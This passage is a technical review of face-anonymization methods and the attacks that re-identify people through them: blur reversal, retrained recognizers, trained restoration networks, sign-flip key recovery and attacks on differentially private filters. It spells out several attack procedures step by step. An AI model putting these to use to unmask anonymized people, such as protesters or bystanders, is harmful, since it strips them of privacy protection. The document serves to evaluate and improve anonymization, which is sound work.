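Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to recover the picture itself, which requires no list of suspects. In their reversal attack, the attacker looks for an image that, when blurred in the same way, matches the released one. If *y* is the released picture, *G* the alteration and *p* its settings, the attack looks for the image *x* that minimizes

‖*y* − *G*(*x*, *p*)‖

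The search starts from random noise. The program blurs its current guess, measures the difference from the released picture, changes every pixel slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this 5,000 times. For the faces shown in the paper, the researchers averaged the results of 30 runs.

This attacker knows the exact blurring software and its settings, how it handles borders and rounds values, which part of the picture it blurred, and how it blended that part with the rest. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this a worst case but consider it somewhat realistic, because some publishers release their code. One of their targets was the code from *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, which blurred the faces in a large public image collection. Compressing or resizing a picture after blurring it would add errors that the attacker would also have to model.

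Common libraries don't apply the Gaussian formula exactly:

- PIL, a Python image library, approximates a Gaussian blur with three rounds of averaging along the rows and three along the columns, and rounds the values after every round.
- In OpenCV, the researchers attacked a blur that gives every pixel in a rectangle the same weight and then rounds the result.

Rounding hinders the search because a tiny change to the guess usually leaves the rounded result the same, so the program can't calculate which changes would improve the guess. The researchers rewrote the blurs so that the program rounds values when it blurs the guess but leaves out the rounding when it calculates how to improve the guess.

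They illustrated the attack by reconstructing faces blurred in PIL and a license plate blurred in OpenCV, but measured accuracy only for PIL. For ethical reasons, they didn't test whether software or people could recognize the reconstructed faces, and instead measured privacy on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and license plates. They tested whether a program trained on clear images could read each altered image before and after the reversal.

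They also ran what they call a discrimination attack, which trains a new digit-recognition model on altered digits labeled with the correct answers. The attack uses McPherson and colleagues' method, but the model chooses among ten digits instead of a list of people. The table gives the share of digits identified correctly.

| Alteration | MNIST: before reversal | MNIST: after reversal | MNIST: retrained reader | SVHN: before reversal | SVHN: after reversal | SVHN: retrained reader |
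|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 48% | 80% | 98% | 57% | 84% | 84% |
| Stronger blur | 13% | 59% | 96% | 30% | 55% | 72% |
| 4 × 4 blocks | 24% | 23% | 84% | 26% | 26% | 55% |
| 2 × 2 blocks | 15% | 15% | 51% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| One block | 6% | 6% | 22% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On license plates, reversing the blur raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88% for the weaker blur and from 26% to 60% for the stronger one. Trying to reverse the pixelation made no difference, and the share stayed between 22% and 25%.

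Reversal fails on pixelation because many different images produce the same pixelated picture. Any image with the same block averages will do so, including the pixelated picture itself, since pixelating it again changes nothing. The search finds one of these images, which usually looks nothing like the original.

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that, of the four methods they compared, a black box over the face is the most private, blur is the least, and pixelation, with or without added noise, is in between. They support this ranking with a mathematical argument about how easily an attacker could tell two people apart from their photos. Blur with unlimited precision doesn't change how easy this is, because every blurred picture corresponds to exactly one original. A black box makes telling them apart impossible. Pixelation can make it harder or leave it the same, depending on the photos,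 so the argument doesn't guarantee any particular level of privacy for pixelation.

### The cost in usefulness

A publisher might accept weaker privacy for more useful pictures. To measure usefulness, Mahloujifar and colleagues altered the faces in several image collections and trained models on the results. The scores below are accuracy in percent for naming the main object in a picture, and average precision (where 100 is perfect) for outlining objects and estimating people's poses.

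| Alteration of faces | Naming objects | Outlining objects | Body position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Blur | 75.0 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| One block | 75.4 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| 4 × 4 blocks with noise | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.1 | 34.4 | 61.0 |

The paper describes blur as the most useful of the four methods, but in this table blur did best only on body position and had the lowest score for naming objects. The methods differ by less than one point on every task, so these results give little reason to choose blur. The earlier ImageNet project similarly found that blurring faces reduced accuracy by at most 0.68 points.

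Most of these tasks barely depend on the face, but a hospital that wants to share patients' expressions needs facial detail. In Wei and colleagues' toolbox tests, an expression classifier was right 71% of the time on clear faces, 54% after a blur with σ = 10, and 25% with σ = 20. With 8-pixel blocks, it was right 15% of the time, about the same as with a black mask and close to the roughly 14% expected from guessing among its seven expressions.

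On these figures, the stronger blur is a poor tradeoff, since the classifier failed to recognize most expressions while ArcFace still identified most people. But the classifier hadn't trained on altered faces, and tests like this can underestimate how useful the images are, just as they can underestimate attackers. A retrained classifier might recognize expressions in pixelated faces much better.

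### How far the two studies conflict

McPherson and colleagues also trained networks on pixelated MNIST digits, in almost the same experiment as one in *Privacy Blur*, and the results agree. Their networks reached 83.4% accuracy with 4 × 4 blocks and 52.1% with 2 × 2 blocks, compared with 83.5% and 51.2% in *Privacy Blur*.

An attacker can recognize a pixelated picture without reversing the pixelation. With 4 × 4 blocks, a program that first tried to reverse the pixelation read 23% of the MNIST digits, while one trained on pixelated digits read 84%. The pictures were equally coarse, but the second program only had to choose among ten answers. Similarly, suppose the block over a person's eyes has an average brightness of 62, and in other pixelated photos that block is usually around 60 for Ana and 90 for Ben. The attacker can choose Ana without knowing any of the original pixels.

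Hao, Güera and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, found the same gap on faces. They used FaceScrub's 530 celebrities at 128 by 128 pixels and compared three attacks. The first used a network trained on clear faces, and the second one trained on both clear and altered faces. In the third, another network reconstructed the face before a recognizer trained on clear faces tried to identify it. These are the rank-1 accuracies for one of their two network designs, where chance is 0.2%:

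| Alteration | Trained on clear faces | Trained on altered faces too | Reconstruction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ about 5 | 0.9% | 80% | 37% |
| 15-pixel blocks | 0.3% | 64% | 4.3% |
| 25-pixel blocks | 0.2% | 41% | 1.3% |
| 35-pixel blocks | 0.2% | 32% | 0.6% |

Pixelation with 35-pixel blocks leaves only nine values. Reconstruction almost always failed, but the retrained network still identified about a third of the people, and the other design identified 37%. The paper's text reports more than 50% for both, which contradicts its table. If some photos in the training and test sets came from the same event, the network may have relied partly on their shared lighting, so accuracy on unrelated photos could be lower.

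Nine values are fewer than the 16 that remain with Mahloujifar and colleagues' 4 × 4 blocks, so their finding that such pixelation resists reversal doesn't show that it would protect someone on a known list. They report that a retrained reader succeeded less often on house numbers than on the cleaner MNIST digits, and they expect faces to be easier to hide than digits because so many people look alike. That expectation is reasonable if an attacker has to consider a whole city, but less so if the attacker has a list of 40 people.

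The right evidence therefore depends on who might attack the photos. An employer trying to identify an employee in a pixelated protest photo has a list of candidates and probably several clear photos of each. McPherson and colleagues' results apply to that case, and they rule out blur, as well as any pixelation as fine as the study tested. Nobody has such a list for the passers-by in a company's published street scenes, so the greater danger there is a reconstructed face, which anyone could submit to a face search site. *Privacy Blur* gives a strong reason not to rely on blur in such a collection, especially if the code is public, but it doesn't measure how many people a search would find.

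Much coarser pixelation may protect people in both cases. In their survey, Wei and colleagues describe cameras with such low resolution that a face covers 2 by 2 pixels or fewer. None of the three attack studies tested a retrained recognizer on faces that coarse. The MNIST results suggest some caution, since a retrained reader identified 22% of digits from a single average brightness value, about twice the rate expected from guessing. This is probably because some digits use more ink than others. The average color of a face could similarly shorten a list of suspects if their skin tones differ and the lighting is consistent.

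## Attacks that restore the face, and generated faces that resist them

A retrained recognizer can name the person in a pixelated photo without producing a clear picture of anyone. In a restoration attack, software first turns the anonymized face back into an ordinary-looking one and then runs face recognition on the result. The optimization attack in *Privacy Blur* did this with the exact formula of the blur, but an attacker can also train a network on examples:

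1. Collect clear photos of many people, who need not include the target.
2. Anonymize them with the publisher's method, which gives pairs of clear and anonymized pictures.
3. Train a network to turn the anonymized picture of each pair into the clear one.
4. Run the network on the target's anonymized photo.
5. Match the restored face against a gallery of clear photos.

Restoring the face has a practical advantage over the parrot attack. It works with an unaltered gallery and recognizer, so the attacker could upload the restored face to a public face search site.

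### Inversion and reconstruction

In *Fantômas*, Todt and colleagues distinguish two processes that make restoration possible. Inversion undoes the anonymization operation. If a filter swaps the left and right halves of a photo, swapping them again restores the original exactly. Reconstruction fills in missing parts based on what faces generally look like. If a patch hides one eye, its likely color and position can be inferred from the other. A reconstructed detail is always a guess. Most restoration attacks combine both processes.

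A toy example shows how a reasonable guess can mislead a recognizer. Each face again has one gray value for the eyes and one for the mouth, and the clear gallery holds Ana (200, 100), Ben (120, 110) and Carla (50, 130). The probe is a new photo of Ana with a mouth value of 102 and a black bar over the eyes. A network that minimizes its squared error learns to output the average of all the clear faces that could be behind the anonymized one:

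restored face = E[clear face | anonymized face]

Suppose training faces with a mouth value near 102 have an average eye value of 130. The network then restores Ana's photo as (130, 102).

| Attack | Probe | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben | Distance from Carla | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (0, 102) | 200 | 120 | 57 | Carla |
| Restoration | (130, 102) | 70 | 13 | 85 | Ben |
| Parrot, with a masked gallery | (0, 102) | 2 | 8 | 28 | Ana |

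Restoration brings the probe much closer to Ana's gallery photo, but even closer to Ben's. The restored eyes look normal because they are average eyes. A network that produces sharper pictures has the same problem, since the sharp details also come from its training faces. A restored face can therefore look convincing but show the wrong person, or look smeared and may still match the right one. This is why Todt and colleagues measured success by how often a recognizer identified the person, not by how good the restored picture looked.

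### Fifteen methods under one attack

Todt and colleagues took the 5,000 people with the most photos in CelebA, about 27 photos each. They used 4,500 people to train the restoration network and 300 others to test it, so the network could not have memorized the faces it had to restore. The remaining 200 supplied background faces for k-Same. The attacker enrolled about 6,000 clear photos of the 300 test people and matched restored versions of their other photos against them, using FaceNet, VGGFace2, ArcFace and a nearest-neighbor program without retraining any of them.

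The restoration network compresses a picture and then expands it. Most of its layers are convolutional, so they combine only neighboring pixels. A single linear layer in the middle lets any part of the input affect any part of the output. Todt and colleagues added it so the network could undo changes that move pixels across the whole picture.

The researchers tested 15 anonymization methods, each at one setting. These included pixelation that left 16 blocks across the face, k-Same with k = 10, and DP Snow with half the pixels replaced by gray. Eleven of the 15 methods were at least partly reversible.

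| Anonymization | Recognition after restoration |
|---|---|
| Block shuffle, pixel relocation | Almost as accurate as on clear photos |
| DP Snow | Close to clear photos |
| Eye bar, blur, pixelation, Gaussian noise, Fawkes, k-RTIO, DP Pix | Partly or largely recovered |
| DP Samp | Very slightly improved |
| k-Same-Pixel, k-Same-Eigen, DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN | At most 15% accurate |

The shuffled photos are the clearest case of inversion. Todt and colleagues' network nearly matched a program written specifically to learn the block shuffle, but it failed when they removed its linear layer. Pix2Pix, a general image-to-image network that Hao and colleagues had used for restoration, also failed on the shuffle.

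Reversing DP Snow mostly requires reconstructing the pixels it turned gray. When half the pixels are gray, the chance that all eight neighbors of a gray pixel are also gray is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Nearly every gray pixel therefore has an intact neighbor, whose color is usually similar to the one that was removed. DP Snow has a formal privacy guarantee for individual pixels, but not for people's identities.

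The partial success on pixelation is consistent with *Privacy Blur*, where reversing pixelation achieved nothing. That attack searched for any image with the right block averages, while a trained network has also learned which of those images look like faces.

The four methods in the last row did best, but 15% would still be 45 times the chance level among 300 people. The 15% limit also applies only to the network Todt and colleagues used, which they deliberately kept simple because they wanted to understand restoration more than to perfect it. They trained it to make pictures structurally similar to the originals, and they suggest that training it to recover identity directly might work better.

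### When leaving the gap empty works better

The parrot attack beat the restoration network on the eye bar, DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and k-Same-Eigen, and even the naive attack came close to it. All four methods remove large parts of the face, so most of what the network adds is guesswork. Todt and colleagues conclude that wrong guesses reduce recognition accuracy more than missing information does, as in Ana's case.

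Restoration worked better than the parrot attack on most of the other methods. But the parrot attacker in this study only enrolled anonymized photos in existing recognizers, without retraining them. Hao and colleagues found that a retrained network can be much stronger than restoration on blurred faces. An evaluator who tries only one of these attacks can easily miss the stronger one.

Accuracy also depends on the gallery. Averaged over the 15 anonymizations and three recognizers, accuracy on restored faces was 49.2% with clear photos in the gallery and 27.1% with anonymized ones. A restored probe looks more like a clear photo than an anonymized one.

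### What the attacker has to match

Todt and colleagues tested how closely the training pairs must resemble the target's photo. They trained networks on blurs of different strengths and used them to try to restore faces blurred at a single strength. Accuracy was highest when the strengths matched and fell as the difference grew. Networks trained on a different kind of anonymization, such as noise or pixelation, did much worse.

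The choice of training faces mattered less. The researchers also trained the network on DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-generated faces, and it still worked well against most anonymizations when tested on the real people in CelebA. An attacker therefore needs access to the right filter, or a good imitation of it, but may not need photos of real people beyond those in the gallery.

### Natural-looking pictures and privacy

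The most natural-looking anonymized faces might seem the easiest to restore, since they should keep more of the original. Todt and colleagues asked 450 regular social media users to rate anonymized and clear photos. Each participant rated ten photos on how far they agreed that the photo was visually appealing, that it showed a natural human being, and that they would use that anonymization on social media.

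The researchers compared the naturalness ratings with a reversibility score, which measures how much restoration improves on the naive attack, relative to accuracy on clear photos. They found no simple trade-off between looking natural and resisting restoration. Fawkes looked the most natural and was highly reversible, but DeepPrivacy also looked more natural than average and was hardly reversible, and the k-Same methods did nearly as well. Some reversible methods didn't look natural.

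Privacy and reversibility are different things, as Todt and colleagues point out, so a publisher can't judge a method's privacy by its reversibility score. If a naive recognizer already identifies most of the anonymized faces, restoration can add little, and the method will seem hard to reverse.

They also ran a separate study in which 98 volunteers judged whether an anonymized photo and a clear one showed the same person, while three recognizers judged the same pairs after restoration. The recognizers generally did better, but only slightly for most methods. The volunteers did better on DeepPrivacy and DP Samp, although both did poorly on those.

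### How DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN replace a face

DeepPrivacy erases the face and replaces it with one produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN). *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) describes the network's inputs as the surrounding picture and seven landmarks (the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders). During training, a generator produces faces while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce faces that the discriminator mistakes for real.

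CIAGAN also fills in an erased face, using the pose as a guide, but adds an input that selects the new face's identity. Another discriminator checks that the generated face has the selected identity. *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) states that CIAGAN can choose only from a fixed set of identities.

Information theory explains why these faces resist restoration. Let *x* be the erased face, *b* the surrounding picture, *l* the landmarks and *z* any other input that doesn't depend on the person, such as random numbers. The generated picture is *y* = *G*(*b*, *l*, *z*), so

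I(*x*; *y*) ≤ I(*x*; *b*, *l*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However good the restoration network is, it can't extract more about the original face from *y* than the surroundings and landmarks contained. There is no operation to invert, because the generator never received the face.

A person can still be identified despite the inequality, because the hair, ears, clothes and background may remain visible and the landmarks show some of the face's proportions. Hanisch and colleagues' retrained ArcFace identified the person in between 30% and 60% of DeepPrivacy photos, from among 1,000 people. If DeepPrivacy erased the faces as intended, the clues must have come from what it left in place or passed on as landmarks. A restoration network that replaces the generated face with another invented one doesn't make those clues any clearer.

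Erasing the whole face also often loses the person's expression. Celona and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on original and anonymized photos, and it assigned the same emotion to both only 53% of the time for DeepPrivacy and 57% for CIAGAN. Increasing the number of landmarks to 68 raised agreement to 72%, and then copying the original's shading and skin color onto the new face raised it to 75%.

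Their privacy test was naive because it used an unadapted FaceNet. The average similarity between original and anonymized faces was 0.21, compared with 0.19 for DeepPrivacy. But the shading comes from a smoothed grayscale copy of the original face, so the generated picture contains information that DeepPrivacy had erased. The test doesn't measure whether a trained attacker could use that information.

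### Diffusion models that copy edges and depth

Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* how much such extra inputs can reveal. They attacked instance augmentation, a method that Orest Kupyn and Christian Rupprecht developed for creating extra training images and also proposed for anonymization. It uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To keep the new person in the same position as the old one, the method conditions the model on the person's outline, an edge map and a depth map, all taken from the original image. Conditioning means giving the model extra inputs that its output should follow.

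To a human viewer, the new faces look very different from the originals. In the original test, an unadapted ArcFace identified only 0.14% of faces in COCO, a collection of everyday photos.

Lorenz and colleagues trained a network to give clear and anonymized photos of the same person similar embeddings. Their attacker needs the same kind of data as a restoration attacker, but skips the restored picture and compares anonymized probes directly with clear gallery photos. If *z* is the embedding of a clear photo and *ẑ* that of an anonymized photo of the same person, training minimizes

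*L* = −log [exp(*s*(*z*, *ẑ*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*(*z*, *w*)/*τ*)]

where *s* is cosine similarity and the sum covers the embeddings *w* of the other people's photos in the same training batch. The loss is small when the matching pair is much more similar than the mismatched ones.

They trained on 3,654 people from CelebA and tested on 3,421 others, leaving the original of each anonymized probe out of the gallery. When the gallery held all of each person's other photos, the best network identified 69.7% of probes at rank 1, compared with about 0.03% by chance. With only one photo per person, it identified 26.3%. A slightly weaker network identified 64.5% with at most five photos per person and 68.1% with all of them, so an attacker gains most from the first few photos.

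The 0.14% and 69.7% figures come from different photos as well as different attackers, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of training alone. But the 69.7% figure is enough to reject the method for anonymizing portraits like these.

The attack's success depended heavily on the temperature *τ* used in training. If one pair's similarity exceeds another's by 0.2, its exponential is 1.2 times as large when *τ* is 1 and 55 times as large when *τ* is 0.05. In a smaller training run, the network identified 56.9% of the probes with *τ* at 0.05 and only 0.7% with *τ* at 1. A researcher who had tried only a *τ* of 1 could have reported an excellent privacy score from an adaptive test.

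To find the source of the leak, Lorenz and colleagues repeated the experiment with different conditioning. These tests used about 100 people, so chance is about 1%:

| Conditioning | Rank-1, all photos in gallery | Rank-1, one photo per person |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, edges and depth | 72.1% | 22.4% |
| Outline and depth | 65.8% | 18.1% |
| Outline and edges | 64.0% | 17.9% |
| Outline only | 21.7% | 3.2% |

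Removing only the edges or only the depth map barely helped, because a depth map of a face also shows where most of its edges are. Removing both reduced the leak sharply. The 21.7% that remained could come from the outline or from backgrounds shared by photos of the same event.

The researchers also simulated an attacker with no access to the anonymization method. They trained a network on edge drawings of clear photos, then converted the anonymized photos into edge drawings and searched with those. The right person was among the first ten results for 4.9% of probes. Ten random guesses would include the right person about 0.3% of the time, so the attack did about 17 times better than chance. The researchers compare their result with 0.03%, which is the chance for a single guess. When the network could train on edge drawings of anonymized photos, the attack's success rate rose to 50.5%.

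### Newer generators and their tests

DeepPrivacy never receives the original face, but many newer methods edit it because that preserves expression and gaze much better. *NullFace* works out the noise from which a diffusion model would regenerate the photo, then runs the model again from that noise while steering the output away from the person's ArcFace embedding. In its main comparison, it also left the eyes and mouth largely unchanged, and AdaFace and FaceNet matched between 0.2% and 0.4% of the results to the originals.

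This is a naive test, since neither recognizer was trained on NullFace pictures. A version that erased the face and painted a new one had a slightly lower match rate but preserved expression, gaze and head pose much less well. The recovered noise evidently contains a lot of information about the original face, and a trained attacker might be able to extract some of the person's identity from it.

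*Beyond Inference Intervention* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents ID²Face, which learns during training to separate identity from everything else in a face. It then combines a partly degraded copy of the original face and its exact landmarks with a random new identity. On two photo collections, ArcFace never ranked the right person first, while AdaFace and another recognizer, TopoFR, did for 0.4% to 1.2% of faces. ArcFace was also used to train ID²Face, so the other two provide a fairer test, but all three tests were naive.

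Yang and colleagues also tested a version that received the original face undegraded. Rank-1 accuracy rose to 41.2%, even with an unadapted recognizer. The degradation evidently blocks most of the identifying information such a recognizer can use, but Lorenz and colleagues' results suggest also testing the finished version against a recognizer trained on anonymized faces.

The same paper remeasured NullFace and found rank-1 accuracies between 0.6% and 2.3%, several times NullFace's published rates. Even naive scores can therefore vary with the test setup. *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (2025) also uses a naive measure, the FaceNet similarity between each photo and its anonymized copy.

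*HYDRO* is an exception, because its authors built it to withstand trained restoration. Earlier work by some of them had shown that an attacker who collects enough pictures from a generator that edits faces can learn to reverse it, as Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*. They take this as a sign that such generators leave a predictable pattern in the new face. HYDRO therefore adds noise to the generated face and has a diffusion model clean it up:

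noisy face = *α* · generated face + *σ* · random noise

HYDRO reduced the success of reconstruction attacks by 85.7% on average compared with competing methods. A reduction of that size would turn a 50% success rate into about 7%. This measurement is better evidence than the argument by HYDRO's developers that nobody can recover the exact generated face without knowing the exact noise. The argument is true, but an attacker only needs to recover enough to identify the person, and Todt and colleagues partly restored faces covered in Gaussian noise without knowing the noise values.

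| Method | Reported privacy result | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| NullFace | 0.2–0.4% matched | Naive |
| ID²Face | 0–1.2% at rank 1 | Naive |
| DeepPrivacy with shading and color | Average similarity of 0.21–0.22 | Naive |
| HYDRO | 85.7% lower reconstruction success | Trained restoration |

In the first three results, an ordinary recognizer rarely identifies the person. Instance augmentation had a similarly low re-identification score with an ordinary recognizer before Lorenz and colleagues trained a network to attack it.

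### Reversal with a secret key

Some publishers want restoration to be possible, but only for people they trust. The police, for example, might need to see the original face in anonymized camera footage. Labarbarie and colleagues use a secret 128-bit key for this. Their method compresses the photo and converts it into noise with a diffusion model, in a way that the same model can reverse. The key determines a list *r* of plus and minus ones, and the method multiplies the noise *z* by this list, entry by entry:

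anonymized noise = *r* · *z*

Flipping the signs of random noise gives equally plausible random noise, so the diffusion model turns it into a realistic new face. To restore the original, the holder of the key converts the new face back into noise and flips the same signs again, which recovers the original noise. The method changes the face but not the background.

The researchers tested this on LFW and compared it with RiDDLE and iFADIT, two GAN-based methods that also use a key. The table shows true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.1%:

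| Method | Recognizer | Anonymized | Restored with the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with key | FaceNet | 0.3% | 38.8% |
| Diffusion with key | ArcFace | 0.6% | 70.5% |
| Diffusion with key | AdaFace | 0.5% | 70.2% |
| RiDDLE, with extra stored data | ArcFace | 0.6% | 29.9% |
| iFADIT | ArcFace | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Restoration with the right key is far from perfect compared with the clear pairs, 99% of which ArcFace accepted. iFADIT did not restore the identity at all. With the diffusion method, a key wrong by a single bit produced a different face or a badly damaged picture. A realistic face from a wrong key may mislead an attacker into thinking the restoration worked.

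The low rates in the "Anonymized" column come from unadapted recognizers, and the only attackers Labarbarie and colleagues tried were people with wrong keys. The arithmetic suggests two stronger attacks. As they describe the method, one key always produces the same list of signs. Suppose an attacker has one clear photo and its anonymized version, and the public diffusion model converts them into this noise:

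| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Anonymized photo | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The signs differ in entries 1, 3 and 4, so the attacker has learned the secret list without the key and can use it on every other photo anonymized with that key. Real conversions are inexact, but an attacker with several pairs could average out many of the errors. A publisher could prevent this by using a new key for each photo.

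A new key wouldn't stop the second attack, which is a reverse test. Flipping signs doesn't change the sizes of the numbers, so both rows contain 0.8, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the same order. Someone with the original photos could compare these sizes to match each original to its anonymized version without restoring any faces.

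## Differentially private image filters

k-Same limits every recognizer, but only if the publisher has the complete collection and one photo per person. Differentially private filters also come with a proof that covers every attacker, and they can process one photo at a time. They add randomness, so the same photo gives a different output on each run. What the proof protects depends on which pairs of images the designer counts as neighbors.

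### The definition

A randomized filter *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighboring images *I*₁ and *I*₂ and any set *O* of possible outputs,

Pr[*A*(*I*₁) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*I*₂) ∈ *O*]

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the original was *I*₁ or *I*₂. Seeing the output changes the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 7.4 for ε = 2. This limit still holds if the attacker processes the output further, for example with a retrained recognizer or a restoration network.

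Computer scientists developed differential privacy for databases. Two databases are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. A photo of a face has no such records. The designer of an image filter could count two images as neighbors if they differ in one pixel, a small patch or the whole face.

Whole-face neighbors would directly limit re-identification. If the attacker has *N* equally likely suspects, each of them would have produced the released picture with at least e^−ε times the probability of the likeliest one. The best guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

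1 / (1 + (*N* − 1) · e^−ε)

With one released photo and 40 equally likely suspects, an attacker's chance of identifying the person is at most 2.8% at ε = 0.1 and 16% at ε = 2, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

### DP-Pix

Fan (2018), in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, introduced DP-Pix, which adds noise to a pixelated grayscale photo:

1. Divide the photo into blocks of *b* by *b* pixels and average the gray values in each block.
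2. Add a random number to each average, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 255*m*/(*b*²ε).
3. Cut off any result below 0 or above 255.

Neighbors are images of the same size that differ in at most *m* pixels. Changing one pixel from black to white moves its block's average by 255/*b*². Changing *m* pixels therefore moves the averages by at most 255*m*/*b*² in total, however the pixels are spread over the blocks. Laplace noise with scale *s* has a density proportional to exp(−|*x*|/*s*), so moving the averages by a total of *d* changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(*d*/*s*). With Fan's scale, the largest possible factor is e^ε.

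Hanisch and colleagues used *b* = 12, *m* = 16 and ε = 2 on faces of 224 by 224 pixels. The scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is then

255 × 16 / (144 × 2) ≈ 14 gray levels

In the table, *b* and ε stay the same and only the definition of neighbors changes. Fan gives the regions of 120 and 360 pixels as examples of what someone might want to protect.

| Neighbors differ in | *m* | Noise scale |
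|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 0.9 |
| A patch of 4 by 4 pixels | 16 | 14 |
| The eye region in a small portrait | 120 | 106 |
| A pedestrian in a street scene | 360 | 319 |
| A whole face of 224 by 224 pixels | 50,176 | about 44,000 |

At a scale of 44,000, the noise turns 99.7% of the blocks pure black or pure white. The choice between the two is almost random, since a bright block with an average of 200 turns white 49.9% of the time and a dark one with an average of 60 does so 49.8% of the time. Larger blocks need less noise, but even if one block covers the whole face, the scale is still 128 gray levels, and the output is a single, very unreliable brightness value.

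The guarantee for 16 pixels extends to whole faces, but it becomes too weak to matter. Turning one face into another can take 3,136 steps of 16 pixels. Each step multiplies the limit by e², so the ε for whole faces is 6,272.

Fan assumes that removing the *m* pixels is enough to protect the information they represent. That is reasonable for a small object in a street scene, but a person's identity isn't confined to a small set of pixels in their face. Recognizers can still identify many people when a black bar covers their eyes. Fan's default of *m* = 16 is also much smaller than the eye region in the paper's example.

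The proof covers one release of one image, and Fan leaves video for later work. If DP-Pix filters 100 frames of a motionless face separately, ε adds up from 2 for one frame to 200 for all of them. If the cutoff at 0 and 255 has little effect, an attacker can average the frames and reduce the noise in each block from a standard deviation of 20 gray levels to 2.

### Identifying people from noisy blocks

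Fan repeated McPherson and colleagues' attack on the AT&T photos of 40 people, with *b* = 16 and *m* = 16, and trained a new network for each ε. The last column shows the most that any attacker could achieve if the same ε applied to whole faces.

| ε | Noise scale | Rank-1 accuracy | Limit for whole-face neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 96.3% | none |
| 1 | 16 | 77.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 43.8% | 4.1% |
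| 0.3 | 53 | 18.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 159 | 3.8% | 2.8% |

With noise at ε = 0.5, the filtered face still looks much like an ordinary pixelated one, but the attacker identifies fewer than half as many photos. An ε of 0.5 would normally count as strong privacy, but the attacker can still name 44% of people from a list of 40, so the faces are not anonymous in any reasonable sense. From ε = 0.3 upward, accuracy is more than five times the limit for whole faces. At ε = 0.1, the attacker identifies three of 80 photos, too few to distinguish from guessing.

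### DP Snow

DP Snow replaces randomly chosen pixels with medium gray and leaves the others untouched. Its guarantee uses a looser version of the definition, which allows an extra probability δ:

Pr[*A*(*I*₁) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*I*₂) ∈ *O*] + δ

Neighbors differ in one pixel. Suppose the filter replaces a share *p* of the pixels. With probability *p*, it covers the pixel that differs, and nobody can then tell the two images apart. With probability 1 − *p*, the pixel stays visible and gives the answer away. DP Snow therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and

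δ = 1 − *p*

δ is the share of pixels the filter keeps, as Reilly and Fan state in *Evaluating Provably Private Obfuscations for Eye and Face Images*. Todt and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the share replaced, but this makes no difference at their setting of 0.5. Hanisch and colleagues list a setting of 0.01, which could mean that either 99% or 1% of the pixels were gray. Their unadapted recognizers did badly on these photos, which suggests 99%. If so, their retrained network identified most of the 1,000 people from about 500 original pixels per photo.

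The guarantee weakens quickly when images differ in more than one pixel. If they differ in *t* pixels and the filter treats each pixel independently, the chance that it covers all of them is *p*^*t*, so δ rises to 1 − *p*^*t*. With half the pixels gray, δ is already 99.9% for ten pixels. To keep δ at 1% for a whole face of 50,176 pixels, the filter would have to leave an average of 0.01 pixels visible per photo, so 99 photos in 100 would be entirely gray.

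Reilly and Fan (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, ran a similar attack on the AT&T faces. Their network identified 4% of photos when DP Snow kept 10% of the pixels, 23% when it kept 40%, 75% when it kept 50% and 91% when it kept 80%. The network probably failed to learn from the noisier photos, since so much identifying information is unlikely to disappear between 50% and 40%. A better-trained network would probably do well on them too. Hanisch and colleagues found that including some less noisy photos in the training data helps an attacker against DP Snow, which supports this explanation.

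Reilly and Fan also tested whether an iris recognition system would accept filtered eye images as genuine. The system accepted 10% of the images that kept 80% of their pixels. It accepted 77% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, was applied to them. The median filter didn't weaken the formal guarantee, which holds under any further processing. The guarantee never ruled out a 77% success rate, and the first test gave a lower rate because it used a weak attacker.

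### DP Samp

DP Samp keeps a few real pixels and fills in the rest. Reilly and Fan adapted it from a method for video:

1. Group the photo's gray values into *k* clusters and take the most common value in each.
2. Divide ε among these values in proportion to how often they occur.
3. For each value, keep a random sample of the pixels that have it.
4. Estimate all the other pixels by interpolating between the kept ones.

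If *c* pixels have a given gray value and its part of the budget is ε′, the number of pixels *x* to keep is the largest that satisfies

C(*c*, *x*) / C(*c* − *m*, *x*) ≤ e^ε′

where C(*c*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* pixels from *c*. For *m* = 1, the left side simplifies to *c*/(*c* − *x*). With 200 pixels and ε′ = 0.1, the filter can keep 19.

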